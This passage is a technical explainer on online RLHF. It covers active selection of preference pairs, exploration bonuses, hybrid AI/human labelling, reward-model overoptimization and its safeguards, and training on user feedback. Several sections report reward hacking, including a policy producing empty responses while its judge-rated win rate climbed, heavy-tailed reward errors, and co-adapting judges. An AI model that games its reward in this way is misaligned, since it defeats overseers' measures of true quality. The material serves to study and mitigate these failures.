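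These experiments replaced human annotators with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, and trained on real human choices. The reward model scored both responses, converted the scores to a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and randomly drew a choice with that probability. It also judged the final comparisons, on 1,000 prompts that the policy had not trained on. The results therefore show how quickly the algorithms learned the simulator's preferences. The simulator's choices followed exactly the formula that the learning algorithm assumed, whereas real annotators get tired, disagree with one another and sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

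### From ten times to a thousand times

The paper also projects that a million labels with information-directed exploration would match a billion offline, a 1,000-fold gain. To make this projection, Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each algorithm's win rate after n choices:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

The win rate is 50% when n equals a, and b sets how quickly it approaches 100%. Two algorithms perform equally well when

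(n_offline / a_offline)^(−b_offline) = (n_online / a_online)^(−b_online)

Solving for the number of offline labels gives

n_offline = constant × n_online^(b_online / b_offline)

In the two reported matches, the number of online labels grows 50-fold, from 20,000 to 1 million, while the equivalent number of offline labels grows 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to 1 billion. The ratio of the exponents is therefore ln 5,000 / ln 50, or about 2.18. The gain, n_offline / n_online, is proportional to n_online^1.18, so each doubling of the online labels multiplies the gain by about 2.3.

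Small errors in the fitted exponents would greatly change the forecast. The table holds the measured tenfold gain at 20,000 labels fixed and varies only the ratio.

| Ratio of the exponents | Projected gain at 1 million labels |
|---|---|
| 2.18 | 1,000 |
| 2.0 | 500 |
| 1.5 | 71 |
| 1.0 | 10 |

The projection extends the offline curve to about 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used. It also assumes that both algorithms would eventually win every comparison with the initial policy. The training set had 200,000 prompts, each used for one comparison, so a million labels would require new prompts or repeated ones. The tenfold saving in labels is a good reason to repeat the experiment with people, but the thousandfold saving is too uncertain for a developer to plan around.

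### Extra sampling, waiting and false confidence

In each batch, information-directed exploration generates 16 responses to each of 64 prompts for the annotator and 16 to each of 64 new prompts, or 32 responses per human label. At 20,000 labels, that is 640,000 responses. Offline RLHF with 200,000 labels needs 400,000 responses for annotators to compare, before it trains the policy. Needing fewer labels therefore offsets much of the extra sampling.

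Waiting is a more serious problem with human annotators. If 40 people take two minutes per comparison, a batch of 64 takes four minutes, because 24 of them have to judge a second pair. Collecting 20,000 labels takes 313 batches and about 21 hours of waiting. This is manageable only if all 40 people are available whenever a batch is ready.

Training could continue while answers are outstanding, but the algorithm would choose new questions without the latest answers and might collect the same information twice. Repetition can also occur within a batch. Asghari and colleagues chose the best pair for each prompt separately, so many of the 64 pairs could test the same gap in the reward model. D-optimal design, a technique developed for planning scientific experiments, avoids this by choosing comparisons that are informative as a set. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) lists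 several adaptations of it to preference data, including one that also models annotators' expertise.

The estimates of uncertainty may also be wrong. All 100 heads use the same internal features. If those features don't capture some kind of factual error, the heads can agree on the wrong answer, and the algorithm is unlikely to select that comparison for human judgment. Asghari and colleagues suggest modelling uncertainty deeper in the network. A simpler safeguard is to keep sending annotators some random pairs, which can expose errors that the heads share. Random pairs also give a fair measure of the reward model's accuracy, because the selected pairs are unusually hard by design.

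### Active DPO

DPO has no separate reward model whose uncertainty could guide the choice of pairs. In 2024, Muldrew and colleagues proposed using the policy's own probabilities instead. Their method first keeps the prompts on which the policy is least predictable, measured by the average of −log π over several sampled responses. It then picks the response pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward, β ln(π/π_ref).

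The second step favours pairs that the policy already ranks with confidence, because a confident mistake produces a large correction. If the policy gives one response a 90% chance of winning, the weight on the DPO update is 0.9 when the annotator picks the other response and 0.1 when the annotator agrees. The method therefore depends on the policy being confidently wrong fairly often.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of this method with random pairs in online DPO, using the same number of labels. AI judges or reward models supplied the labels and measured the win rate against the starting model. The table shows some of the results for harmlessness, averaged over three runs. The last two columns show the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, a check on whether the policy lost general ability.

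| Judge | Policy | Win rate, random pairs (%) | Win rate, active selection (%) | Accuracy change, random (points) | Accuracy change, active (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5 | 78.5 | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma 2B | 68.5 | 65.1 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1 | 72.7 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
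| Beaver 7B | Gemma 2B | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| DeBERTa | Gemma 2B | 78.9 | 97.4 | −12.4 | −0.4 |

With the two stronger judges, active selection did not consistently help and sometimes clearly hurt. It helped Gemma 2B with the other two judges, because some of the runs with random selection collapsed. In one example with Beaver, the policy gave only empty responses by step 500, while its win rate according to the judge rose above 70%. Active selection seems to have prevented such failures, but the results with random selection varied so much that a few bad runs account for the difference.

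Selecting pairs also lengthened each cycle of sampling and training from 9 seconds to 181. With cheap AI labels, a developer could use that time to collect more random pairs instead. Three minutes of computing would cost little compared with paying people to label a batch, but selection would still be worthwhile only if it improved the policy.

These results are compatible with those of Asghari and colleagues, who used disagreement among reward estimates to choose pairs. A policy may be unpredictable simply because it has many equally good ways to answer, and a large implicit reward gap is nearly the opposite of disagreement. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, on policies of at most 7 billion parameters. Still, Ye and Benton also found that selecting samples did not help, so a developer should always test a selection rule against random pairs.

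### Bonuses for unfamiliar responses

A selection method can only choose among responses that the policy writes. If coverage is poor and the policy almost never writes the best kind of answer, annotators will rarely see it. Exploration bonuses change the training objective to make unfamiliar responses more likely. They follow the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty, which treats an untested option as if it were as good as the evidence allows. The policy is then more likely to try the option, which either turns out to be good or yields evidence that it isn't.

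Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved that ordinary sampling can fail badly without such a bonus. In their example there are only two possible responses, and the initial model rarely gives the better one. Online DPO then has a substantial chance of remaining well short of the best policy for at least

0.5 × e^(1/(8β)) rounds

That is about 260 rounds when β is 0.02 and about 134,000 when β is 0.01. A small β lets the policy move far from the initial model, but the policy first has to find a response good enough to justify the move.

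Their algorithm, XPO, pairs a response from the current policy with one from the reference model and minimises

DPO loss + α × sum of ln π(reference model's responses)

The added term lowers the probability of the reference model's responses, which leaves more probability for other responses. The DPO loss limits this where annotators have judged the familiar response better. XPO has a guarantee that the number of judgements it needs doesn't depend on how well the initial model covers good responses. The guarantee requires Bradley-Terry preferences, a model family that includes the best policy, a limit on how far any policy's probabilities can differ from the reference's, and a single distribution of responses that covers every policy in the family reasonably well. It also assumes that training finds the true minimum of the loss, which is difficult with a neural network.

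In a test with Llama 3 8B, XPO scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2 after three rounds, compared with 27.3% for the same procedure without the bonus. On Arena-Hard the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. Xie and colleagues warn that repeated runs can differ by 3 to 4 points, so these leads could be due to chance.

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, showed that optimistic methods can still select unhelpful comparisons. For example, suppose there are three possible responses, A is good, B and C are equally poor, and nobody has yet judged A. VPO, one such method, may treat B and C as promising because their rewards relative to A are unknown. It then draws both responses in each pair from its optimistic policy, so annotators keep comparing B with C, which provides no information about A. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, this has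 at least a 16% chance of lasting about 11,000 rounds.

XPO avoids that problem by always including a response from the reference model. But if the reference model is poor, nearly every new response beats the reference's, so the comparisons don't show which new response is best. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the latest policy with one from the policy before it, and use the latest policy as the baseline for measuring uncertainty. They prove that the total shortfall over T rounds grows no faster than T^((β+1)/(β+2)), apart from other factors, and that their method avoids the exponential delays of earlier ones. But the proof covers only a single prompt, and the bound includes the square of the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text. They report no experiments.

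A third approach bases the bonus on the comparisons collected so far. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call their method DEPO. It describes each pair by a vector ψ, the difference between the language model's internal representations of the two responses, and computes

b = γ × √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ), where V = λI + the sum of ψψᵀ over past pairs

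The bonus b is large for differences that past pairs rarely contained. With λ = 1 and a difference vector of length 1, for example, the square root is 0.1 if 99 earlier pairs differed in exactly this direction and 1 if none did. The guarantee requires that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward is a linear function of known features.

Zhang and colleagues compared DEPO with online DPO, XPO and a newer exploration method, POPO. The first two columns below show results for Llama 3 8B. The others show the percentage of LiveCodeBench programming problems that a 7-billion-parameter coding model solved on its first attempt, after training that used test results to decide which program was better.

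| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Win rate on prompts like those in training (%) | Easy problems (%) | Medium problems (%) | Hard problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1 | 72.5 | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| XPO | 38.2 | 72.9 | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| POPO | 40.1 | 73.2 | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 74.1 | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

DEPO came first in every column, but mostly by small margins, and its performance depended on its settings. Doubling the exploration weight lowered its win rate in the second column to 72.4%, level with plain DPO.

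It is also unclear how much the bonus contributed. In the practical version, b appears inside a sigmoid function, and under the default settings it is typically about 0.02. A value that small can change the strength of an update by at most about 2%. POPO uses a similar term without b, so its results should be nearly the same as DEPO's if everything else is equal.

None of the three optimism papers reports a saving in human labels close to that of Asghari and colleagues. The experiments in the optimism papers mostly compare scores after a fixed number of rounds, with a model or a program as the annotator.

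### Sending only the difficult pairs to people

Developers can also save human effort by having an AI annotator label most pairs and asking people about the rest, as Miranda and colleagues did in their 2025 work on hybrid preferences. It is difficult to find the AI annotator's mistakes without paying people to check every label.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for mistakes by training a reward model on the AI labels and checking where it disagrees with them. Their procedure has four steps:

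1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those labels, then scores both responses in each pair. The software subtracts the score of the labelled loser from that of the labelled winner.
3. If the difference is large and positive, the AI label stays. If it is strongly negative, the software reverses the label without asking anyone. People judge pairs in between, beginning next to the reversed ones, where the AI labels are least reliable.
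4. A new reward model trains on the trusted AI labels and the human ones, with each human label counted several times so that the far more numerous AI labels don't drown it out. The cycle then repeats.

The researchers ran this on a quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the whole dataset. People judged 6% of all the pairs in Anthropic's dialogue data and 7% of those in the Reddit summary data. On test pairs, the final reward model was 89.6% accurate on dialogue and 88.0% on summaries, compared with 74.7% and 78.8% for GPT-4o. The researchers then trained policies with DPO on each set of labels and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the results with the starting model.

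| Labels used for DPO | Win rate on dialogue (%) | Win rate on summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, with the same number of human labels on random pairs | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| RLTHF | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7 | 60.2 |

RLTHF therefore did at least as well as full human labelling with only 6% to 7% as many human labels. Xu and colleagues think it did slightly better because the way it selected the reward model's training data excluded many pairs with noisy or biased labels.

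The saving may be smaller in practice. An accuracy of 90% is far above people's usual rate of agreement on Anthropic's dialogue data, so the human labels in this experiment were probably unusually consistent. Less consistent labels would make the AI annotator's mistakes harder to find. The method is weakest against systematic errors. If GPT-4o always favours longer answers, the reward model learns the same preference and gives the biased labels a large positive difference, which puts them in the trusted group. People check fewer than 0.1% of the pairs in that group. A larger random check, split by features such as length, would be a useful precaution and take little extra work.

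In RLTHF, spreading the human labels over several rounds raised accuracy by up to 4.2 points compared with collecting them all at once, but very small batches had no clear advantage over somewhat larger ones. Each additional round requires more computing and another wait for annotators, so Xu and colleagues recommend about two batches.

Human labels can also guide the AI annotator directly. For each new pair, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) retrieves similar pairs that people have judged and adds them to the annotator's prompt as examples, so one human judgement can influence many AI labels. Several language models then vote on the new pair.

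The same kind of routing works between a reward model and a stronger AI judge. The system in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* calls the judge only for pairs that differ greatly from the reward model's training data. It ignores uncertainty about pairs on which people are evenly split, because a better judge can't settle those. With the same number of calls to the judge, this gave more accurate preferences than choosing pairs at random.

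When annotators want different things, a developer also has to decide whose judgements to collect. An AI annotator may predict some people's preferences well and others' badly, so selecting pairs only for the average gain can leave a minority with poor labels. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) rates the accuracy of each person's labels from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to people with low ratings and to any group the developer wants to prioritise. In the paper's main setting, a person whose labels rate 0.7 gets about 2.5 times the weight of one whose labels rate 0.9, and being in the priority group doubles a person's weight.

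A 4-billion-parameter model predicted each individual's preferences, and three larger models estimated which predictions were likely to be wrong. Using true labels for the selected 20% of comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap in preference-prediction accuracy between a policy trained only on AI labels and one trained only on true labels. The saving in labels is much smaller than RLTHF's, but the task is harder because the labels have to reflect many individuals instead of one shared standard. The individuals were synthetic. Ding and colleagues also chose all the comparisons in advance, so the experiment did not test whether the method can keep up with a policy that changes during training.

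## Updating the reward model as the policy changes

Even well-chosen comparisons cover only responses written before annotators made them. A reward model trained on those comparisons can rank the initial policy's responses accurately but score its responses inaccurately a few hundred updates later, because training changes the policy's responses and favours those the reward model scores too highly.

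### How an accurate reward model goes wrong

Selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed, with variances of 3 and 1 respectively. A response that scores 4 points above average is then expected to be only 3 points better than average, because quality accounts for 3/(3 + 1) of the difference in score on average. Training therefore improves quality less than it raises scores, but responses with higher scores are still better on average.

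The reward model's score can rise while quality falls if a pattern the model learned from its training data no longer holds for the policy's responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to favour length. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data, and the score keeps rising even though the extra length no longer helps.

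Collecting more judgements of the initial policy's responses may not keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes. A reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the closest approximation for the responses in its data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this approximation is generally not the best one for the responses the policy gives later in training, even with unlimited data.

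Some fixed judges stay accurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a judge's scores with an answer key for 25,600 responses that a small policy wrote during training. The average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the policy never learned to get undeserved reward. But the run was short, and correctness is easier to define than a preference.

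### The law of over-optimization

Gao and colleagues needed to measure true quality at many points in training, which would have been too expensive with people. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from most of those labels. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters then trained on a small model's scores while the gold model tracked the true reward. For reinforcement learning, the results fitted this formula:

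R(d) = d(α − β ln d), where d = √KL

R is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy, and KL is the KL divergence from that policy. The constant α sets how quickly the reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down. This β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty. The gain peaks where the slope, α − β − β ln d, is zero:

d = e^(α/β − 1)

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 20.

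| KL divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.84 |

The peak is very sensitive to β. With α fixed, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to about 106 and raise the gain there from 1.8 to 3.1. In the experiments, larger reward models had a lower β, while α hardly changed, so a somewhat better reward model can support much more training. This sensitivity also makes it risky to choose a stopping point in advance from an estimate of β.

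Larger policies started with higher gold rewards and gained less from training than smaller ones, but their rewards peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of n responses and the policy's weights never change. This method's gains followed a different curve, d(α − βd), and it used much less KL divergence, so a KL limit that is safe for one method is not necessarily safe for another.

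Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace gold reward. Correcting for length changed the balance between KL divergence and win rate but did not stop over-optimization.

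The 2022 study found no clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

Raising K far above ln M therefore adds risk but no benefit. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the useful limit on K by only ln 10, or about 2.3. In the experiments, the number of comparisons M ranged from 600 to 300,000, so ln M ranged from 6.4 to 12.6. Ignoring constants, this 500-fold increase in labels would improve the achievable gain by about 40%.

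The predicted growth closely matched experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, although for the smallest reward model the data couldn't distinguish √ln M from ln M. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy, and all the comparisons were of that model's responses. The slow growth therefore applies to collecting more comparisons from a fixed model, and comparisons of a changing policy's responses might help more.

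### Refreshing the reward model in rounds

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the value of new comparisons. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula gives an extra gain of

β × d × ln k

At the peak in the example, four stages would add 0.4 × 4.5 × ln 4, or about 2.5, to the original gain of 1.8. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same after each refresh and that the distances can be summed. It can't hold for an unlimited number of stages, and the 2022 study didn't test it.

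Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of reward model updates with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the latest policy responded to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared the responses. The researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on these comparisons, then trained a policy on its scores for 6,000 steps. They varied what carried over from one round to the next and ran nearly every configuration eight times.

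Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Training on only the newest 1,000 was less effective but still much better than training on the 1,000 from the first round, so the source of the responses matters as well as the amount of data. Meta's experience with Llama 2 also favours keeping old data, because the model lost some skills when it was trained on only the latest responses.

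Averaging the scores or the weights of old and new reward models did little better than using the newest one alone. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score did nearly as well as training on all the comparisons.

Restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model in every round was the most reliable choice. A policy that continued from the previous round kept the damage from earlier over-optimization, and its responses had become less varied, so further training had little to select from. Its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had new data. Starting from a blend of old and new weights allowed steady improvement but did not restore badly damaged runs.

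Refreshing the reward model reduced over-optimization, but some remained after four rounds in every configuration. In the first round, the gold reward became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200, whereas by the fourth round it stayed positive. Gains levelled off after three rounds. The models were tiny by current standards. Wolf and colleagues also trained for a fixed number of steps instead of stopping when the gold reward peaked, so continuing the same policy across rounds may work better if training stops before the gold reward falls.

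### Adapting without new judgements

Some methods try to keep the reward model current without paying for more labels. Ackermann and colleagues retrained it on the old comparisons but gave more weight to pairs that the current policy was more likely to write:

weight = π_now(A) × π_now(B) / (π_initial(A) × π_initial(B))

On summarisation, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with three stages of this procedure won 73.6% of comparisons against reference summaries, up from 62.9% with ordinary PPO. The reweighting may explain only part of the gain. Raw weights vary enormously, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001. With that change, a pair that has become a million times more likely counts less than 2% more. They also moved the reference for the KL penalty to the latest policy at each stage. In a separate set of single runs, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with only the moving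 reference won 67.5%, and the full method won 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three.

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update a small part of the reward model at every training step. The reward model receives the policy's internal representation of each response as well as the text, and trains on pairs made from the responses it scored highest and lowest. The method raised length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.9 to 6.1 points with little extra overhead. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a related method that discards ambiguous responses before the update.

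Both methods use the reward model's own scores to determine which responses count as good. If the reward model wrongly favours a style, the update can strengthen that preference, because no outside signal corrects it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and a judge that adapt together can settle into a new and less visible form of exploitation.

### Written feedback from an expert

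In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Christine Ye and Joe Benton kept the outside judgements but tried to learn more from each one. Their method is for tasks in which experts can judge a response well but have time to judge only a few. The basic loop has four steps:

1. A weak judge, built from the same model as the policy, scores each response, and the policy trains on those scores.
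2. An expert regularly scores a small sample of responses. Training stops when the expert's scores fall.
3. The expert writes detailed feedback on a few of the policy's latest responses.
4. The researchers use the feedback to update the weak judge, and training resumes.

A stronger AI model played the expert in both of their experiments.

| | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and weak judge | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
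| Stand-in expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Task | Write a 1,000-word story on a given topic | Write a 1,000-word plan for the first experiment in an AI alignment project |
| Training prompts | 500 | About 300 |
| Gain from training directly on the expert's scores | 39 points out of 100 | 18 points out of 100 |

The last row gives the benchmark for success. Direct training took on the order of 100,000 expert scores. Ye and Benton measured how much of this gain their cheaper methods achieved:

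gap recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (benchmark score − starting score)

On stories, for example, recovering 35% of the gap means an improvement of about 14 points.

One method of updating the judge changed only its prompt, usually by adding a scoring rubric that the expert model wrote from ten graded examples. The other fine-tuned the judge to reproduce the expert's written assessments and scores. The table shows the share of the gap recovered and the reduction in expert-graded samples compared with direct training.

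| Judge | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original weak judge, with training stopped at the peak | 8% | 39% |
| Updated through rubrics in the prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer samples |
| Fine-tuned on fewer samples | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer samples | 100%, with 10 times fewer samples |
| Fine-tuned on more samples | 100%, with 3 times fewer samples | 100% |

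Rubrics helped with stories, but almost all the improvement came from the first rubric rather than later updates. For research plans, rubrics did no better than the unmodified judge. Ye and Benton suggest that a more capable judge gains less from explicit guidance. Putting a few examples of the expert's grading in the prompt was mostly ineffective, except when the judge was given separate examples for each story topic, which recovered about 35% of the gap with around 5,000 samples.

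Fine-tuning worked much better but needed thousands of graded samples to start. Fine-tuning on only a small number made Qwen's scores agree less with the expert's than they had before fine-tuning. The smallest number of samples used for stories was 3,000 at the start and 1,500 more for each update.

Another test supports collecting new feedback during training. Ye and Benton trained new policies from scratch with each of the fine-tuned judges from different rounds. Judges from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap, but the first-round judge, which had seen only the initial policy's stories, did not. All the judges agreed with the expert about equally well on responses close to the initial policy's, so the difference appeared only after several hundred steps. The later judges had also trained on more samples, which may explain some of their advantage.

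The saving could make expert feedback affordable. A tenfold reduction would lower the cost of having human researchers score the plans from the earlier estimate of $7 million to $700,000, and 40 people could finish in about six weeks. Writing comments may take longer than giving a score, however.

#### Comments and scores

Training on written feedback made the judge much more robust than training on scores alone. Ye and Benton trained one version of the story judge to predict only the expert's score, using as many samples as the largest fine-tuning budget. Each update brought its scores back into line with the expert's, but over-optimization always began again within 200 steps. A judge trained on comments without scores did as well as one trained on both, and recovered about 80% of the gap.

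A comment can identify the weakness that lowered a story's score, which the judge would otherwise have to infer from the number. But the scores-only judge also produced its number directly, while the others wrote out an assessment first, so some of their robustness may come from reasoning before scoring. Testing a judge that reasons but learns only from scores would help separate the two explanations.

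Earlier studies also found written feedback efficient, though they used it to train the policy rather than a judge. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) matched PPO on summarisation with 20% of the samples. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* describes a similar approach that needs only a small amount of human-written feedback, and tests it on summarisation and programming.

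#### Choosing samples and checking for decline

Ye and Benton compared selecting responses for expert review at random with selecting those the weak judge scored inconsistently or those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither alternative to random selection made the updated judge agree better with the expert. Agreement differed more between two prompts written from the same samples than between the selection methods' averages.

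This result is narrow because the researchers tested only prompts, which can hold five to ten graded examples, and chose those examples from about 100 responses. Asghari and colleagues achieved large savings by choosing informative pairs, but they were training a reward model on thousands of comparisons, so the two results can both be right.

With prompted judges, most of the expert's work went into measurement. The expert graded 10 examples for a rubric, but another 800 to choose the best rubrics for stories and 100 more for each check for declining quality. These checks came every 50 steps because over-optimization was hard to reverse. Fine-tuned judges were robust enough that Ye and Benton could update them at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps without frequent checks.

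They also looked for a warning sign that would take fewer resources to measure. For each prompt, they measured the correlation between the weak judge's and the expert's rankings of the responses, using each score's distance from the prompt's average. The correlation fell during training, and it fell faster for judges that were easier to exploit. But the expert's scores sometimes dropped while the correlation was still positive, and a reliable measurement took around 1,000 expert scores. Stories could also deteriorate suddenly, for example by becoming incoherent or far too long.

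Ye and Benton tested two tasks with only one or two runs of each method, and repeated runs with the same data varied noticeably. The expert was an AI model, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with people who disagree, tire or write shorter comments. The expert's score was both the source of feedback and the final measure of success, but training on it for too long made the responses repetitive, and Ye and Benton had to choose a cut-off by hand. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean good writing or good research.

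### Comparing the safeguards

Developers can also limit how far the policy exploits a reward model's errors, or stop before the damage becomes serious.

| Safeguard | New judgements needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | None | A small change in the policy can still exploit a very large scoring error |
| Early stopping | Regular checks of true quality | Quality can fall sharply between checks |
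| Ensemble of reward models | None | The models may share the same error |
| Fresh human judgements on a schedule | A new batch each round | Expensive, and annotators can make systematic errors |

A KL penalty requires the fewest resources of these options. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked much like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but did not raise the gold reward at any given KL divergence. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

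The KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose the initial model writes a certain nonsense response once in a million times, and the reward model gives it a reward of 10,000. A policy that writes it once in a thousand times raises its average reward by about 10, while its KL divergence rises by less than 0.01. The penalty is negligible, and the policy's other responses need not improve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can happen whenever the distribution of errors is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not rare enough to offset their size.

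Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward model's errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, weakening the KL penalty can lead to arbitrarily large real gains. The two open reward models they examined seemed light-tailed. A search for high-scoring nonsense found only small rewards for text that the initial model would almost never write. But errors in real reward models are probably related to quality, so the proof offers limited reassurance. Capping the reward removes the most extreme case.

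Early stopping requires an independent measure of quality, because the reward model's score keeps rising after actual quality peaks. The right time to stop is also hard to predict. *SimHack* (2026) found that policies with the same starting point began exploiting their rewards at very different times under different training settings. A policy that rarely exploited the reward at first could still learn to do so quickly, so checks have to continue throughout the run. If a human expert's judgement costs $70 per research plan, each check of 100 plans would cost $7,000.

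Signals that take fewer resources to collect than a check can help a developer decide when to run one. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking changes in the distribution of scores, disagreement between judges, and responses with unusually high rewards but weak support from other tests. It also advises against evaluating the finished policy only with the reward model used to train it.

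An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and treats disagreement as a warning. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of combining the scores are limits or approximations of one formula:

combined reward = −β × ln(average of e^(−r/β))

Here β is the KL coefficient. Suppose three models give a response scores of 1, 1 and −2. Their average is 0, but with β at 1 the combined reward is about −1. A response that all three models score at −0.5 would rank higher, because differences between the scores lower the combined reward. The combined reward is close to the average when β is very large, and close to the lowest score when β is very small.

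*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) presented ensembles as an effective remedy, using a gold reward model in place of human judges. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human preference data and found that ensembles reduce exploitation of the reward model without eliminating it. Several exploits survived because the models in the ensemble made the same errors and so did not disagree. Wolf and colleagues' results also suggest that an ensemble is a poor substitute for new comparisons when the reward models are small.

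Scheduled human judgements are the only safeguard in the table that gives the reward model new evidence about the policy's current responses. A fixed schedule is simple to staff, but the interval has to be shorter than the time the policy takes to find and exploit a serious error in the reward model. A developer can also run small checks between rounds and bring the next round forward if quality drops. Keeping earlier checkpoints is also important, because a better reward model may not repair a policy that has already over-optimized.

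New judgements correct only the faults that annotators notice. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out a second kind of over-optimization, which arises when people's labels don't reflect what they actually want. If rushed annotators approve persuasive but wrong answers, each new round of labels further trains the reward model to score such answers highly.

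## Training on feedback from users of a deployed model

Developers can also train on feedback from the people who use a released model. But most users never give feedback, and those who do often can't tell whether a response is right.

### From a user's action to a reward

| Signal | How it can enter training | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, such as a thumbs-up or a heart | A positive or negative label for one response | The opinions of people who never rate |
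| Accepted edit | A positive reward if the user accepts the edit, or if it is still in the file later | Faults that appear after the user moves on |
| Follow-up message | A penalty for a complaint, or a guide to what the response should have been | Failures that the user politely overlooks |
| Abandonment | Often nothing, because its meaning is unclear | Whether the user was satisfied or gave up |

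Users usually rate one response at a time, so their ratings don't form the preference pairs that DPO needs. Developers can train a reward model to predict the ratings, or use Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a method related to DPO that needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each response.

Accepted edits show how the choice of reward shapes behaviour. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab feature suggests code as a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how to train it to make a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

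0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when p, the probability that the user accepts it, is above 25%, so the policy gets a higher reward by making no suggestion when p is lower. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions.

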